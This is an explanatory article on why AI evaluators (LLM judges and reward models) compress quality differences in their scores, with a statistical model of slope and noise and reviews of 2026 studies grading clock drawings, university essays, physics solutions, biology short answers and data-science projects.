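# Why AI evaluators compress quality differences at the low end of the scale

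## How AI evaluators score, and what it means to compress a scale

An AI evaluator is a model that scores or ranks outputs, such as chatbot answers, code or student essays. Developers use evaluators because there is far more output than people can read. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that learning what language models can do and whether they are safe requires continuous, high-volume evaluation. Language models now do much of that grading.

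Some researchers have found that AI evaluators give poor and terrible answers nearly the same score, and that both scores are too high. Others have found that evaluators compress both ends of the scale, grade weak work accurately, or grade too harshly. These findings are hard to compare, partly because several different errors can produce similar summary statistics.

### Ways of scoring

AI evaluators come in two kinds. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade an output or choose between outputs. A reward model is trained to give any output a single number, usually by fitting it to records of which of two answers people preferred (the standard method is Bradley–Terry training). Developers then use that number to train another model, which gradually learns to produce whatever scores well.

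In pointwise scoring, the evaluator grades one output alone on a scale. In a sample prompt from the handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the evaluator explains its reasoning before giving a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the evaluator sees two outputs and picks the better one. A reward model learns from pairwise comparisons but scores each output alone.

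A rubric defines what each score means. The sample rubric of Dubois and colleagues runs from 1, for an answer with no relevant content, to 10, for a complete answer that shows deep understanding. They apply it to a question about where statisticians chose to reinforce aircraft in the Second World War. "The areas with the least bullet holes" is correct but gives no reason, and earns about 3. An answer that also explains that planes hit in those places often did not come back earns 9 or 10.

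A reference answer, a known good answer given to the evaluator for comparison, serves a similar purpose. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge's prompt contains the task, a reference solution and the solution to grade, and a weighted rubric divides up 100 points. Such aids can cause anchoring, in which a number, example or earlier output that the evaluator sees influences the score.

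Developers use evaluator scores for training as well as for benchmarks. *Rubricon* (2026) used rubric grades as the reward for further training of a small Qwen model on 1,204 health prompts. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) uses scores to select training data. Three judges grade answers about EU financial regulation from 1 to 5 against the official answer, and a pair of answers becomes training data only if all three judges agree on the better one and at least one judge puts it 1.5 points or more ahead. After release, scores feed dashboards and alerts, as Morandi describes in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). The key measure for an alert is recall, the share of truly bad outputs that the evaluator flags.

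The choice between pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring depends largely on the use. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade mathematics solutions, assigns pairwise comparison to collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring to tasks that need a calibrated absolute judgment, such as reward modeling and rubric grading. Compression mainly affects pointwise scoring, because simply choosing between two outputs involves no scale.

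### Leniency, compression and discrimination

Suppose five outputs deserve 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on a ten-point scale, and four imaginary evaluators grade them.

| Output | True score | Lenient | Compressed | Scattered | Compressed at the low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
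| Average error | | +1 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Calibration slope | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

A lenient evaluator shifts all scores upward, and a severe one shifts them downward. If a lenient evaluator adds one point to every score, the order of the scores and the gaps between them stay the same, and subtracting one point from each score corrects it.

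Compression means that a given difference in quality produces a smaller difference in score. For example, an evaluator that halves every gap can still have the right average, but it scores weak work too high and strong work too low. This pull toward the middle from both ends is called central tendency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of models that grade clinical tests, cites earlier reports of it in the grading of summaries, dialogue and instruction following. The calibration slope measures compression as the average change in the evaluator's score for each one-point change in the human score, which stands in for the true score.

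Discrimination is how reliably an evaluator puts two outputs of different quality in the right order. The scattered evaluator has the right average and a slope of exactly 1, but it swaps A with B and D with E.

Real evaluators can differ widely in average error yet correlate about equally well with human scores. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. One model averaged 30 points above the human scores and another 189 points below, but their correlations with those scores were 0.50 and 0.53. An evaluator can also have a small average error but large errors on individual answers. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), Grok 4.3 was too generous by only 2.01% on average, the least of the four lenient judges, but its scores were typically off by 13.03 points in either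 direction, the most of all five judges tested.

An average error near zero can also hide compression. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found that Kimi-K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had an average error of −0.01 on a six-point essay scale but still squeezed its scores toward the middle, like every other model they tested. Morandi warns of the extreme case, in which a scorer gives every item the population average and so has an average error of zero, even though its scores don't distinguish good items from bad ones.

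As Rangel and Davalos observe, a uniform shift in scores and a pull toward the middle can produce similar agreement with human raters, but subtracting a constant corrects only the shift.

### A model of the score

A simple model holds these faults apart:

score = f(quality) + noise

The curve f describes how the evaluator's average score rises with quality. Its steepness at any point is the local slope, b. A slope of 1 preserves quality differences, while a slope of 0.3 shrinks a one-point difference to 0.3 points. Leniency moves the whole curve up without changing b. Noise is everything else that moves a score, and its standard deviation is σ.

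AI evaluators' scores are noisy. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judge models rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most frequent score. Pairwise verdicts are also noisy, and *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) tests for this by giving a judge two identical texts and checking whether it names a winner. Averaging repeated grades removes only part of the noise. In Sunkavalli's essay data, variation between repeated runs accounted for 7.8% of the total variance, but another 14.3% came from judges reacting differently to particular essays, which averaging repeated runs cannot remove.

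Take two outputs whose true quality differs by Δ. If b is roughly constant between them, their scores differ on average by bΔ. Each score carries its own noise, so (assuming the two noises are independent and follow a normal distribution) the difference between the scores has standard deviation √2σ. The better output gets the higher score with probability

P(correct order) = Φ(bΔ / (√2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. With Δ = 1 and σ = 1, a slope of 1 gives Φ(0.71), or about 76%. A slope of 0.3 gives Φ(0.21), about 58%, which is not much better than a coin toss.

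Ranking accuracy depends on the ratio of b to σ, because a flat curve causes errors by making score differences too small to stand out from the noise. If the noise shrinks along with the slope, to σ = 0.3, accuracy returns to 76%. With no noise and no rounding, compression preserves the order completely. An evaluator that squeezed all its grades between 6.0 and 6.1 would still rank every pair correctly, and anyone who knew the curve could stretch the scores back out.

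A small gap Δ lowers the probability just as a small b does. Li, Qin and Sheng (2025), in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, judged Google's Gemini "prone to poor discrimination" when it graded academic papers. But all 246 papers had appeared in three leading journals, so the true differences in quality may have been slight.

Rounding scores to whole numbers hides more of the difference between outputs. With a slope of 1 and no noise, two outputs a full point apart always get different whole-number scores. With a slope of 0.3, their unrounded scores are only 0.3 apart. If those scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between two whole numbers, rounding makes them equal 70% of the time, even when the judge is perfectly consistent.

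Giving an AI evaluator a finer scale does not guarantee finer scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to grade chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 distinct values, and two answers to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking the same model directly which answer was better cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. When the individual scores tied but the reference labels favored one answer, the direct comparison was 78.5% accurate, so the model could distinguish many answers that it had scored equally.

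*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports slopes of judge score against human label from 0.29 to 0.44, so the example's slope of 0.3 is realistic. Errors in the human labels also flatten the slope, so the fair comparison is with a value below 1. A judge no noisier than a single human rater would have a slope above 0.50, and all the judges fell short of that. Fixed thresholds work poorly at such slopes. A judge with a slope of 0.3 would shrink the widest possible gap on a 1–5 scale from four points to 1.2, so only noise or rounding could get a pair past the 1.5-point threshold used in *FinRegQA-EU*.

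### The claim under test

Low-end compression means that the slope b is smaller among weak outputs than among strong ones. The last column of the table shows this pattern, with a slope of 0.5 from A to C and 1 from C to E. With noise of one point, this evaluator would correctly order two weak outputs a point apart about 64% of the time, and two strong outputs a point apart about 76% of the time.

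Inflated scores for weak work do not establish low-end compression, because the lenient evaluator also overrates A and B but keeps the gap between them intact. Central tendency is harder to rule out. The evaluator that compresses both ends of the scale and the one that compresses only the low end give A, B and C identical scores. They differ only on D and E, so they cannot be distinguished by studying weak work alone.

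Locating compression on the scale requires the evaluator's average score at each level of human score, with the scatter around it, for enough outputs at both ends. The differences between neighboring averages then show b directly. Rangel and Davalos report part of this data for 18 openly available models and 1,000 school essays. Essays that human raters scored 1 received 2.15 on average from the models, and essays they scored 6 received 4.00. A human difference of five points became 1.85, an average slope of 0.37. This is strong compression, but the endpoints alone do not show where it occurs, since b at the bottom depends on the steps from 1 to 2 to 3. If anything, the models' scores were further off for the strongest essays, by 2.00 points against 1.15 for the weakest, though only ten essays had a human score of 6.

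*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers typically validate judges by their agreement with humans, most often measured as a correlation or a rate of matching preferences. A uniform shift or rescaling of the scores doesn't change a correlation, so the lenient and the compressed evaluators in the table both have a correlation of 1. The evaluator compressed at the low end has a correlation of 0.98, but so would one compressed only at the top, which would grade the five outputs 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7, so the correlation alone can't show which end of the scale is compressed.

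Pooling answers to different prompts makes the correlation even harder to interpret. The judge in the study by Landesberg had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall figure reflected agreement about which prompts drew good answers. The mix of outputs also matters, because a correlation falls when the sample covers only part of the quality range, an effect called range restriction. In a simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) moved a related reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing the spread of the answers while holding the judge's error rate constant.

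Two raters can rank outputs similarly even when one spreads its scores much further apart. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compares a judge with one human rater on 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contains the raw output of a decompiler (a tool that reconstructs source code from a finished program) and a version cleaned up by a language model. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77, but the judge's gap between raw and cleaned code was 2.8 times the human's. Almost all of the disagreement was in the scores for the raw code, the weaker output of each pair. With only one human rater, the comparison cannot show whether the judge or the human was wrong about the raw code.

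## Studies in which weak work is scored too high

Four studies from 2026 break down the errors of AI evaluators by the quality of the work. They cover clock drawings by older people, school essays and two sets of university assignments. In all four, the evaluators scored the weakest work too high and the strongest work too low, often by as much.

### Clock drawings

In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Clinicians use the test to screen for cognitive impairment, so mis-scoring the worst drawings can lead them to miss cases. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* compares language models that accept images with vision models trained for this task. It uses 597 drawings selected from a long-running survey of Americans aged 65 and over, with 100 drawings for each score from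 1 to 5 and 97 for a score of 0.

Extreme scores are rare in most collections of graded work, so an evaluator that always gives scores near the middle will usually be nearly right. In this balanced set, it would often be far off. But the language models were shown only one drawing at a time, so they had no information showing that the set was balanced, and they may have scored the drawings as if most were middling.

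The researchers tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model received the drawing and a short description of all six scores, but no examples. GPT-5 did best, with an average error of 0.67 points. The best of the trained models was a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a set of patches. It learned from human scores in the same survey and had an average error of 0.52 points. The two did equally well on a looser measure, coming within one point of the human score on more than 90% of drawings.

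The looser measure obscures the errors at the ends of the scale. Of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, GPT-5 gave 34 the correct score, 57 a 1, and the other six something higher. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 22 the correct score and 60 a 4. Its errors in the middle were smaller and more evenly split between too high and too low. Gemini and Claude compressed the scale even more, and Gemini gave a 5 to 3 of the 100 best drawings. GPT-5 showed the same pattern on drawings from a separate group of Thai patients.

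Some of this is unavoidable because no drawing can score below 0 or above 5, so any error at either end of the scale moves the score toward the middle. The vision transformer uses the same scale, but it erred toward the center on 25.6% of drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

But GPT-5's average error was also 29% larger than the transformer's, so lower overall accuracy may explain much of why its rate of errors toward the center was 33% higher. GPT-5's calibration slope was only 0.049 lower. The transformer also had an advantage, because it had learned in training how human raters in this survey use the scale.

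GPT-5's fives did not separate the best drawings from the second best. The researchers point out that it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, so it was willing to use the top score. But it gave a 5 to only 22 drawings that deserved one. The researchers argue that GPT-5 can recognize extreme drawings but tends not to give them extreme scores. A grader that could see the difference but gave few fives would still give more of them to the better drawings.

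The argument works better for the low end, where GPT-5 does seem reluctant to give zeros. It gave a 0 to 34 drawings that deserved a 0 and to only 2 that deserved a 1. It could evidently distinguish many of the worst drawings from the slightly better ones, but it gave too few zeros.

### Two changes to the prompt

The researchers changed GPT-5's prompt to test two possible explanations. The first was that the model had no clear idea of what a 0 or a 5 looks like, so they added 30 scored drawings, five for each score. The second was that medical language made the model cautious, as if an extreme score amounted to a diagnosis, so they removed the clinical wording and asked GPT-5 to act as an expert in image quality instead of neuropsychology.

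| Prompt | Average error | Correct scores for drawings that deserved 0 | Correct scores for drawings that deserved 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without clinical wording | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped mostly at the top of the scale. At the bottom, the gain from 35% to 41% was six more drawings out of 97. Removing the clinical wording made the scores worse overall and left almost no correct fives, so medical caution does not seem to be the cause. The wording may even have helped the model by indicating what kind of drawing to expect.

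Accuracy was lower for the worst drawings than for the best only after the researchers added examples to the prompt. Even then, the gap was 11 percentage points, about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance. More notably, accuracy for the worst drawings varied little across the three prompts, from 35% to 41%, while accuracy for the best drawings ranged from 5% to 52%.

If the same holds for other tasks, adding examples could turn compression at both ends of the scale into compression mainly at the low end. A developer who saw the average error fall might not notice that weak work was still scored too high, because most of the improvement would be in the scores for good work.

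### University assignments

OpRaise, a larger study led by researchers at the University of Cambridge, used 761 essays, reports and other assignments that university staff had already marked. The 125 psychology students who volunteered the work were from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. British universities mark such work out of 100, where 70 or more is a First, the highest class, and below 40 is usually a fail.

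Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same assignments without seeing any marked examples. For each model, the researchers tried 27 prompts on a fifth of the assignments and used the most accurate one for the other 608. All three chosen prompts told the model roughly what share of work falls in each grade band.

OpRaise's May 2026 report, *AI in University Assessment*, gives as its main result that every model, on average, gave several points more to an essay that a human had marked 50 and several points less to one that a human had marked 75. In the University of Cambridge's announcement of the report, *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the project's leader, Deborah Talmi, complains about the top of the scale, describing grading that "underestimates brilliance".

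Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, report calibration slopes of 0.30 for Claude, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.25 for GPT-5.4. For the three models combined, the fitted line predicts an AI mark of about 57 for work that humans marked 50 and about 64 for work they marked 75, so a gap of 25 points shrinks to about 7.

The paper also reports average errors by grade band:

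| Human mark | Average error of the AI marks |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

The errors at the two ends of the scale are nearly equal in size and opposite in direction. The models also graded slightly too harshly overall, which lowers every row by a similar amount, so the changes between rows are a better measure of compression than the errors themselves. The error changes by 8.7 points between the two lowest grade bands and by 8.0 points between the two highest. The bands are too broad to give exact local slopes, but these figures show no special problem at the low end.

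The study contains less evidence about weak work than its size suggests. Only nine of the 305 assignments from Cambridge and Nottingham had marks below 50, and none had failed. The figure for the lowest band therefore comes almost entirely from Manchester Metropolitan, where agreement between the models and the human markers was also lowest.

Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times. The marks for a given assignment typically varied by less than a point, so random variation cannot explain the errors. With so little variation, a model that only compressed the scale would rank the assignments almost exactly as the human markers did, but the models' rank correlations with the human marks were only 0.34 to 0.67, depending on the model and university. The low slopes therefore reflect both the narrower spread of the AI marks and real disagreement about which assignments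 are better.

On 63.4% of assignments, all three models marked higher than the human markers, or all three marked lower. If the models' errors had been independent, this would have happened on only 18.8%. Averaging the three models' marks therefore left the compression in place.

Corsi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models share a bias, but the human marks could also be partly responsible. Each assignment had only one final human mark, and if that mark was too low, three accurate models would all appear to score too high. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate errors in the human marks from the models' errors.

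### An almost flat line

Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found an even lower slope. They chose 50 first-year bioscience essays from a pool of 450 to cover low, medium and high marks. They used GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant through ChatGPT's ordinary web interface, as a student would. The models marked each essay on seven criteria, and the researchers combined the seven marks into an overall mark.

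The AI mark rose by an average of only 0.038 points for each extra point in the human mark. On the fitted line, an essay with a human mark of 50 gets an AI mark of about 66, which is 16 points too high, and an essay with a human mark of 80 gets about 67, which is 13 points too low.

A slope of about 4% probably reflects more than compression. The spread of the AI marks for individual criteria was between 28% and 76% of the spread of the human marks, depending on the model and setup. If the AI and human marks had ranked the essays the same way, the slope would have been in that range too, so the models must often have given higher marks to different essays than the human markers did. The human marks may have contributed to the low slope, since a single academic marked each essay and the fit included marks for separate criteria, such as presentation and the use of sources.

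The fit also cannot show whether scores are compressed more among weak essays than among strong ones, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere.

The study shows how much the setup matters. When ChatGPT marked the essays one after another in a single chat, its average overall mark rose to more than 73, against 66.1 for the human markers, and its marks were the most compressed. General leniency and compression both raised the marks of weak essays in that chat. The researchers suspect that the model gradually shifted its standard, but they kept the essays in the same order throughout and did not test for this effect.

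ChatGPT's marks were less spread out when it was given human marks, with or without the markers' written feedback, than when it marked each essay separately with only the rubric. On the clock drawings, however, scored examples had reduced the compression.

Kay and colleagues suggest that vague rubrics may be part of the cause. Neighboring levels often differ by a single word, such as "excellent" instead of "outstanding", and an experienced marker may have a feel for the difference that a language model lacks. They did not test this by rewriting the rubric.

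### Low-end compression or central tendency

These studies show central tendency, the pull of scores toward the middle of the scale. None establishes that compression is stronger among weak work, although the clock-drawing results suggest how that could happen when a prompt includes examples.

The size of the error at each end of the scale depends on how far that end is from the mark at which the evaluator and the human markers agree, so comparing the two errors can be misleading. In the bioscience study, the fitted line puts that mark at about 67. A mark of 50 is 17 points below it and a mark of 80 is 13 points above, so the error was larger for weak essays even though the slope was the same throughout.

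The same effect works in the opposite direction for the school essays that Rangel and Davalos studied, where the error was larger at the top (2.00 points) than at the bottom (1.15 points). But the average human score was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 6, so the strongest essays were about three points from the average and the weakest less than two. The error per point of distance from the average was similar at both ends, 0.65 at the top and 0.59 at the bottom. This calculation assumes that the models and the human raters agree near the average, which is roughly right, since no model's average error exceeded half a point.

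The comparison is simpler for the clock drawings because both ends of the scale are equally far from the middle. Given the counts of correct and near-correct scores, GPT-5's average error must have been at least 0.71 points for drawings that deserved a 0 and at least 0.96 for those that deserved a 5. With the original prompt, GPT-5 appears to have been less accurate at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

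The models in the school essay study rarely used the extreme scores. The typical model gave a 1 to only 8% of the essays that human raters scored 1, and gave the matching score to only 3% of those scored 5 or 6. On 36 essays, at least two-thirds of the models missed the human score by two points or more. Their scores were too low for 24 of these essays and too high for 12, so the worst shared errors were mostly on strong work.

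Essay length is a partial explanation. The human raters gave much higher scores to longer essays, while length affected the models' scores less. The typical model therefore scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than the human raters did, and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower. Since the human raters mostly gave short essays low scores and long essays high ones, this alone would produce some compression at both ends. It isn't clear that the models were wrong, because human raters who reward length for its own sake would also make the models look too generous toward short, weak essays.

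Earlier studies have mixed results. According to Corsi and colleagues, Wetzler and others (2025) found that AI marked undergraduate psychology essays more leniently than instructors did when the work was weaker and more harshly when it was stronger. According to Kay and colleagues, Usher and Faraon (2025) found a pattern closer to low-end compression, in which ChatGPT gave weak work higher marks than humans did but agreed with them more as quality increased. Students in that study wrote questionnaires in teams, a more structured task than writing an essay, so the better agreement on strong work may be due as much to the task as to the evaluator.

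Newer models may behave differently. Rangel and Davalos also gave 50 of their essays to four models from Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. They measured agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance, penalizes large errors most, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Fable scored 0.748 and Opus 0.734, about the same as the 0.745 between two human raters, while the best openly available model scored 0.604 on the full set of 1,000 essays. But a typical batch of 50 essays from this collection contains only about four with a human score of 1 and four with a 5 or 6, which is too few to show whether these models still compress the scale, or at which end.

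## Studies in which weak work is scored accurately or too harshly

Some AI evaluators give weak work nearly the same scores as humans do, and others mark almost everything down. A study of physics marking at University College London found both badly inflated and nearly accurate scores for the same problems.

### Physics solutions

Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, had language models mark GPT-4o's solutions to 18 university physics problems in classical mechanics, quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. GPT-4o had answered each problem three times, and the researchers chose it because its answers varied most in quality. They also marked the answers themselves, using the same marking scheme they gave the models, and fitted a straight line relating each model's marks to their own, both as percentages.

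The slope of that line is the calibration slope. The line's intercept is the predicted mark for a solution that a human gave 0. A perfect marker would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.

| Marker | Solutions per prompt | Intercept | Slope | Predicted mark for a perfect solution | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 3 | 88.3 | 0.11 | 99 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 81.9 | 0.15 | 97 | 0.26 |
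| GPT-4o | 3 | 78.8 | 0.23 | 102 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini-high | 3 | 31.4 | 0.69 | 100 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 16.9 | 0.76 | 93 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 1 | 30.7 | 0.69 | 100 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1 | 9.6 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 98 | 0.87 |

The models that marked three solutions at a time did this marking in March 2025. On o1's line, a worthless solution gets 88 and a perfect one 99. The paper's text gives these early markers slopes of 0.10 to 0.31, but its table gives 0.69 for o3-mini-high, which was already much better than the rest. By January 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to the ideal line, but on two of the problems it marked about 31 points lower than the human marker.

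All eight lines end near 100, so the models scored perfect solutions about right and made their errors mostly on flawed ones. The Cambridge-led study of university assignments instead found a central tendency, in which the strongest work lost as much as the weakest gained. A physics solution can be completely correct and earn full marks, which hardly ever happens with an essay, and that may be why the models had so little trouble scoring the best solutions.

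As with the bioscience essays, a straight-line fit cannot show where on the scale the compression occurs. There were also few weak solutions. GPT-4o's answers earned 83% on average in mechanics and 87% in quantum mechanics, but only 59% in electromagnetism. The low end of each line depends heavily on electromagnetism, which the early markers scored most generously. On one electromagnetism problem, GPT-4o's marks were 89 points above the human ones. It was marking its own solutions, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

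The human marking rules also widened some of these gaps. They gave 0 to solutions that forced the right final answer out of faulty steps, so a model that gave credit for the right answer would look extremely generous on those solutions.

Compression can matter little for ranking solutions but a lot for applying a fixed pass mark. ChatGPT-5.1 compressed its marks more than DeepSeek-V3.2 did, but its marks correlated more strongly with the human marks, and the two models' average errors were almost the same (9.2 and 9.5 points). ChatGPT-5.1 would probably rank solutions at least as well. With a pass mark of 40, however, it would be much worse at failing weak work, because a solution that a human gave 20 gets about 45 on ChatGPT-5.1's line and about 21 on DeepSeek's.

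### Newer models or single marking

The improvement between the two rounds may have come from better models, a change in the marking procedure, or both. The early models marked all three solutions to a problem in one prompt, while the later ones marked each solution separately. Seeing one solution can anchor the marks for the others, so marking in batches may have made the marks more similar. Donaldson and colleagues did not have an early model mark solutions one at a time or a later model mark them in batches, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from better models.

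The table limits how much the marking format can explain. Slopes among the models that marked solutions in threes ranged from 0.11 to 0.69, so batch marking doesn't force a nearly flat line. ChatGPT-5.1, which was given one solution at a time, had practically the same line as o3-mini-high, which was given three, so single marking was evidently not enough to remove the inflation.

The marking scheme also had mixed effects. When the researchers withheld it from the early models, GPT-4o's slope fell from 0.23 to 0.08 and o3-mini-high's from 0.69 to 0.56. But o1's slope rose from 0.11 to 0.33, and its correlation with the human marks from 0.46 to 0.71. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better without the scheme. A detailed scheme seems to help only if the model can apply it.

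### Partial credit

In a further test, the researchers wrote out solutions by hand, some perfect and some containing common student mistakes. The models' marks were almost exactly right for the perfect solutions but much less accurate for the flawed ones, with a slight tendency to be generous.

The models agreed with the human marker more on some kinds of mistake than on others. In one solution, a student did the first parts of a relativity problem correctly and then left out a required transformation. Every model gave it 7 out of 13, with the same marks for each part. In another, a student used 0.16 meters for a distance given as 0.15. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip, gave credit for the later steps and awarded 4 out of 5. The human marker decided that the wrong number invalidated the later steps and awarded 1. The researchers acknowledge that another human might have marked it as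 Gemini did.

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) found the same difficulty with partly correct work in short biology answers and measured it at every score level. The study used answers written in Hebrew by 152 high-school students to two questions, one about how carbon monoxide from smoking impairs exercise and the other about how anemia does. A good answer to either question contains ten elements, and an expert recorded which ones each student included, so scores ran from 0 to 10.

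The researchers then counted the elements on which other graders disagreed with the expert. The graders included a second human expert, a small language model trained on 669 earlier answers, and large models that saw ten scored examples for each element.

| Question and grader | Expert score 0 | Expert score 3 | Expert score 6 | Expert score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking: second human | 0 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
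| Smoking: small trained model | 0.09 | 1.33 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Smoking: GPT-5.2 | 1.10 | 2.45 | 2.96 | 0.09 |
| Smoking: Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 1.61 | 0.09 |
| Anemia: second human | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Anemia: small trained model | 0.17 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Anemia: GPT-5.2 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 2.61 | 0 |
| Anemia: Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.57 | 4.38 | 4.06 | 2.18 |

These counts also give the score for answers that contain none of the ten elements or all of them, because each disagreement adds a point to an answer with none and takes a point from an answer with all ten. GPT-5.2 therefore gave answers with none of the elements about 1 point out of 10 and answers with all ten about 10, so its scores rose by an average of roughly 0.9 points per element.

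In the middle of the scale, grading errors can cancel. A grader that wrongly credits one element and wrongly denies another disagrees with the expert twice but gives the same total. GPT-5.2 has trouble grading half-right answers accurately, which may or may not involve compression.

Accuracy on answers that deserve 0 doesn't extend to all weak work. When an answer to the smoking question contained only three of the ten elements, GPT-5.2 misjudged about two and a half elements. An answer with nothing right may be easy to grade because nothing in it could arguably earn credit. The second human grader had little trouble anywhere on the scale, so the half-right answers were not too ambiguous to grade.

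More examples helped mostly in the middle of the scale. When GPT-4o had two examples for each element instead of ten, its disagreements on smoking answers with an expert score of 5 rose from 2.4 to 3.5, while those on worthless answers rose only from 0.6 to 0.8. In the clock-drawing study, scored examples also did little at the very bottom of the scale, but that was where GPT-5 was still inaccurate.

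Claude Opus 4.5 is the exception. On the anemia question it gave worthless answers 5.6 points out of 10 and perfect answers 7.8, a slope of about 0.2. On the smoking question its slope was about 0.9, although the two questions are very similar and have the same rubric. The averages suggest that only about seven anemia answers had an expert score of 0, but Claude was nearly as far off on answers with a score of 1 or 2. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues call the behavior erratic. They took their prompts from earlier work with GPT-4o, and prompts written for Claude might have produced different results. A developer who had checked Claude only on the smoking question would not have found the problem on the anemia question.

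Earlier studies of short answers had mixed results. According to Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, Grévisse (2024) also found that models grading answers in medical courses agreed with humans most on completely right and completely wrong answers. Chang and Ginter (2024) found that GPT-4 gave failing grades to too few answers in Finnish university courses.

### Harsh graders

The harshest marks come from a study of data-science projects. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models grade 56 projects that third-year statistics students had written and teaching assistants had already marked. For these projects, students choose a question, find data, write the code and report what they found. The study compares the models' marks with the teaching assistants' on 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total.

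On average, all seven models gave lower marks than the teaching assistants. Claude Opus 5.5 was 41 points lower, GPT-6 Sol was 48 points lower, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the least harsh, was 6 points lower. GPT-6 Sol's average error was the same size as its average shortfall, so it marked almost every project down.

The models ranked in a different order on how well they told projects apart. Opus 5.5's marks had the highest correlation with the teaching assistants' marks, at 0.74, and GPT-6 Sol's correlation was 0.61. Haiku's marks were the closest to the assistants' on average but had the lowest correlation, at 0.46.

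A gap of 40 points or more does not mean that the teaching assistants overrated the students' work by that much. The graders had a slightly altered rubric and, unlike in the main experiment with AI-written projects, were not told whether the code ran. The teaching assistants may also have been generous, since some students had never written code before the class. Alexander reports average differences and correlations but no slopes, so it is unclear whether weak projects lost more points than strong ones.

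Harsh grading can also reduce the score differences among weak projects. If a grader takes 48 points off everything, any project worth less than 48 gets 0, because the scale has no lower marks. A developer would then see few differences among the worst projects, just as with a grader that gives them all 60. Some rubrics are designed to do this. In Alexander's main experiment, a project that passed off generated data as real scored 0 overall, however good the rest of it was, and 15 of the 21 first attempts by Haiku received 0 for this reason.

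A harsh grader does not necessarily notice more faults. Alexander took one good AI-written project, planted a different fault in each of seven copies, and had every model grade each copy three times. Six of the seven models gave 0 to the copy with generated data, while Haiku gave it 100%. The other faults had little effect on the scores. Opus 5.5 gave 82% to both the original and a copy whose main result was wrong. GPT-6 Sol took off 15 points when the statistical model lacked an adjustment reported in the paper, but only 5 for the wrong main result. The test used a single project, and a model's repeated grades for the same project typically differ by a few points anyway.

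### How much severity varies

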